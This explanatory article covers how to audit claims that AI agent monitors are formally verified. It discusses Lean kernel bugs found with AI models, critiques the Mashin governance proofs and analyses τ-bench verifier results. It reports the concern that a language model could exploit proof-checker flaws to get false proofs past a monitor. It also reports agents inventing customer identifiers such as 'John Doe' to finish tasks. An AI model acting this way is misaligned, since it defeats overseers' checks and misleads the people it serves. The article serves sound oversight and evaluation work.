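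This was one of several kernel faults. In the Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* credits Patrick Hulin, working with GPT-5.6 Sol, with finding another a week earlier. *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* lists three more ways to prove a false statement, two through the kernel and one through the runtime. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found them with the company's internal models. All three need deliberately constructed input, so a developer is very unlikely to trigger them by accident.

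These faults weaken the argument that, because the kernel rejects every error, a language model can safely write a monitor's proofs. The kernel still catches ordinary mistakes, but a model might find a flaw in the kernel and exploit it to get a false proof accepted. Leo de Moura, who created Lean, said of the July bug that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels". None of the reports involves a proof about an agent monitor. A reviewer can reduce the risk considerably by rechecking proofs with repaired tools.

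### An audit in seven steps

The steps below are in order because each depends on the one before. For example, there is no need to check a theorem's axioms if the theorem is about something other than the claim.

The theorem statement is worth reading before any summary of it, because a summary can claim more than was proved. People described lean-zip as verified from end to end, but one of its main theorems states only that compressing data of less than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. It does not cover a file that an attacker made by hand. For the payroll monitor, a good theorem would state that every trace the monitor allows satisfies the rule, and its definitions would be short enough to follow down to individual events.

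To check whether a theorem depends on a safeguard, a reviewer can remove the safeguard and rerun the proof. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet so that it no longer ignored repeated requests, and the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known the specification left out this requirement. That reply is acceptable if the system's users also know about the omission.

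The next step is to list the axioms and unfinished proofs that the proof depends on, using `#print axioms` in Lean or `Print Assumptions` in Rocq. In Lean, a good list contains nothing beyond the standard axioms `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. An entry that mentions `native_decide` means the proof relies on compiled code, and such an entry exposed the false proof of Fermat's theorem. Kumar's proof left no such sign, so proofs from an outsider or a language model also need checking with a repaired version of Lean and an up-to-date second checker.

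The next step is to identify the code that runs. The developer should be able to point to the function in the deployed program that returns "allow" or "block", and say whether it is the proved definition, a translation of it or a separate program. Even a faithful translation can fail in ways the proof does not cover. In Verdi, a function translated from proved code ran out of stack space when one machine fell more than 500,000 requests behind.

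A reviewer can ask the developer to list the trusted base, which depends on how the developer got from the proof to the running code. A good list is most specific about the small programs that connect proved code to everything else, because 11 of the 16 bugs were in those programs. VeriMon's list, for example, includes the parsers and the connecting code. An entry such as "the running system implements the model" is too broad, because it assumes what the reviewer wants to find out.

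If the model and the running code are separate, the claim depends on how the developer compared them. A proof that they agree covers all inputs. If the developer relied on tests, a good report states which two programs the tests compared, how the developer generated inputs, and whether the tests detected planted faults. The number of tests alone is weak evidence, since Cedar's team missed bugs despite running millions of tests a day.

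Judging a claim that a monitor is formally verified requires knowing what produces the events it checks. A good explanation describes the event mapping, reports tests of it on actions with known effects, and lists the actions the mapping cannot capture and how the monitor handles them. It also includes the results of attempts to bypass the monitor.

The final check is to rerun the proof on the version in use. The developer should supply the source, a command that rebuilds every proof, and a way to confirm that the deployed program was built from that source. The proof assistant must also be current. Brossard advises organisations that use Lean for security to recheck their existing proofs with the repaired kernel.

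### A governance system with proofs in Rocq

*Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (McCann, 2026) makes the kind of claim this audit is meant for. Programs on Mashin, the paper's platform for running AI workflows, cannot act directly. They issue directives, such as a request to call a language model or fetch a web page, and the platform runs four checks before carrying out each one. McCann claims that all effects are governed, including those of programs not yet written.

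The central theorem, proved in Rocq, is about a property called gov_safe. The property uses a flag that is true or false:

- In the case that matters, the flag starts as false.
- Any governance check sets the flag to true.
- An outside action may happen only while the flag is true.

McCann proved that every program run through the platform's checks has this property, even if the program never ends. A program that acts without any check violates the property, so it does rule something out, but it is much weaker than the summary suggests.

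Suppose a platform checks whether an agent may send payroll.csv to paste.net, gets the answer "no", and sends the file anyway. This run satisfies gov_safe because a check sets the flag to true whatever the answer. A platform that checked only the agent's first action would also satisfy gov_safe, because nothing sets the flag back to false.

Mashin's model does neither of these things. By definition, it stops when a check fails, and a separate theorem states that a denied directive leads to no outside action. The model is therefore safer than its central theorem requires. A stronger version of gov_safe would set the flag to true only after all checks had passed, and would reset it after each directive.

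The proofs also cover only certain policies. Mashin's decision about a directive depends on the program's trust level and its list of capabilities (permissions for particular kinds of action). For example, one theorem is that untrusted code cannot make web requests. The decision does not depend on what the program did earlier, so these theorems do not cover the payroll rule. They also do not cover what happens inside a directive that runs a shell command.

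McCann reports 454 theorems in 36 modules with no unfinished proofs, but the paper lists only 32 modules, and its breakdown of theorems by type adds up to 548. These discrepancies do not make any theorem false, and a reviewer can count the theorems and modules in the public source. The total is a poor measure of assurance anyway, because McCann classes only 30 of the results as core. Two of the paper's five headline results have only pen-and-paper proofs. One of them is that no computable function can replace the language model in such a system, although McCann also notes that language models are computable.

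A verification with no unfinished proofs can still rely on axioms. Mashin keeps a log in which each entry contains a hash, a short code calculated from the earlier entries, so that later changes can be detected. Its proof takes as an axiom that different inputs always have different hashes. No real hash function has this property, because there are more possible inputs than codes of a fixed length. Cryptographers often make this simplification, and it is reasonable here, but the accurate claim is that nobody can alter the log unnoticed without finding two inputs with the same hash.

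Establishing which code makes the decisions is harder. McCann writes that a component called Kore makes them, and that Rocq generated Kore's code from the proved definitions. But the tests found that a hand-written part of the platform had denied a command the specification allowed, because a name was missing from that part's list of capabilities. Hand-written code was therefore making at least some decisions at that time. A buyer should ask which function returns the verdict in the current release.

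The trusted base consists of Rocq's kernel, two Rocq libraries, the absence of hidden effects, and the assumption that the platform implements the model faithfully. The last is too broad. McCann acknowledges the gap between the model and the platform, and relies mainly on tests and on the generated code to narrow it.

### What 70,000 agreeing inputs support

McCann's team translated the Rocq specification by hand into a 148-line program in Elixir, the platform's own language, and tested seven properties on about 10,000 random inputs each. The missing capability turned up on the 188th input, and after the repair there were no disagreements.

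Only one of the seven properties directly compares the platform's decisions with the specification's. Another compares hashes, and most of the rest are general rules, such as that a higher trust level never removes a permission. So only about 10,000 of the 70,000 inputs show that the decisions agree. If those 10,000 tests are independent, the 3/n bound allows up to 3 wrong decisions in 10,000, seven times the rate it would allow with 70,000 tests.

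McCann also gives two accounts of what the tests compared. McCann refers to the deployed platform when describing the method, but lists as a limitation that the tests did not involve it directly. The fault the tests found suggests that they ran at least part of the platform's real code.

Random tests may not be necessary here. The specification has 14 kinds of directive and eight capabilities, which can form 256 different sets. With the four trust levels that McCann names, there are 14 × 256 × 4 = 14,336 combinations. The team could compare the two programs on all of them, which would eliminate sampling error for decisions about single directives.

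McCann says this method follows the one used for seL4, an operating-system kernel, and for s2n, Amazon's software for encrypted connections. He says seL4's developers tested a specification written in Haskell against C code, and he calls the agreement of the random tests "the same evidentiary standard".

This is wrong about seL4. In 2009, its developers published a machine-checked proof in Isabelle that the C code refines an abstract specification of the kernel. The Haskell version helped them design the kernel and write an intermediate specification, but their verification claim rests on the proof, which covers every input, whereas McCann's tests cover only the inputs that someone tried. The proof has its own trusted base, since it assumed that the compiler, some assembly code and the hardware worked correctly.

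McCann is more accurate in his section on related work, where he calls testing against the Haskell specification an intermediate step towards full verification and says Amazon's specifications were verified against the C code by automated reasoning.

A reviewer could accept that, in Mashin's formal model, no outside action happens without an earlier check and a denied directive causes no outside action. The reviewer could also accept that tests on about 10,000 inputs found one fault in the platform, which the team repaired. The paper does not support the broader claim that the deployed platform has the same assurance as seL4.

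### Whether agents still finish their tasks

A monitor can pass the whole audit and still block too much to be useful. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) proposes two measurements. Applicability is the share of actions that are correct and that the verifier allows. Safety is the share of allowed actions that do not fail silently. Both measure single actions, although users care about the whole task.

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured whole tasks in *The Verifier Tax*. They ran two small language models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks from τ-bench, three times each. The agent had to follow rules such as checking a customer's identity before changing a booking. It acted freely in one setup, while in another it planned each step first and a verifier given the rules could reject its proposals.

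This verifier was the same language model with different instructions, not a formally verified monitor. After three rejections in a row, the agent's last proposal went through anyway, and this happened in 28 runs. Sah and colleagues then checked every run for violations and counted a task as safely completed only if there were none.

| Language model and tasks | Verifier | Completed safely | Completed with a violation |
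|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | No | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | Yes | 0.0% | 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | No | 0.0% | 21.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | Yes | 0.6% | 20.9% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | No | 0.7% | 28.0% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | Yes | 4.7% | 20.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | No | 2.6% | 2.3% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | Yes | 2.9% | 2.6% |

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* cites this τ-bench experiment. The survey attributes the low rate of safe completion to agents finding other unsafe routes, but the table doesn't support that explanation well. Safe completion was just as rare without the verifier, so the verifier cannot have caused the low rate. In three of the four comparisons, the verifier raised the rate slightly.

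According to the survey, the verifier blocked 94% of the forbidden actions that GPT-OSS-20B proposed in retail tasks. This is also hard to reconcile with the other results, because 93.7% of that model's retail runs contained an invented identifier, such as a made-up customer number. The verifier and the later check probably used different definitions of a violation.

In one such run without the verifier, a customer did not want to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The system accepted this, and the benchmark counted the task as a success. Sah and colleagues propose a fixed rule that rejects any identifier that did not come from an earlier lookup. A monitor could enforce this rule, and someone could prove that it does. The agent would then have to ask the customer again or give up.

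Agents' ability to recover after a rejection is therefore important, but the evidence here is limited. In one airline run, the verifier rejected a flight change because the agent had not checked the customer's identity. The agent then asked for identification and completed the task safely. In retail, GPT-OSS-20B had only three safety rejections and recovered from none of them. A rejection alone made little difference to the success rate, which was 18.7% for runs with a rejection and no other error and 21.3% for runs with neither.

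The effect on token use was clearer. Agents used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens with planning and verification, although part of that increase came from the planning. A proved monitor that runs as ordinary code would avoid calling a language model for each check, but the agent would still use tokens on further attempts. Both models are far weaker than today's leading ones, which may recover from a rejection much more often.

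A buyer should therefore ask for results on whole tasks, preferably the buyer's own, with and without the monitor. The results should separate tasks the agent completed safely, tasks it completed with a violation, and tasks it did not complete. For GLM-4-9B on the airline tasks, those numbers were 1, 42 and 107 out of 150 runs without the verifier, and 7, 31 and 112 with it.
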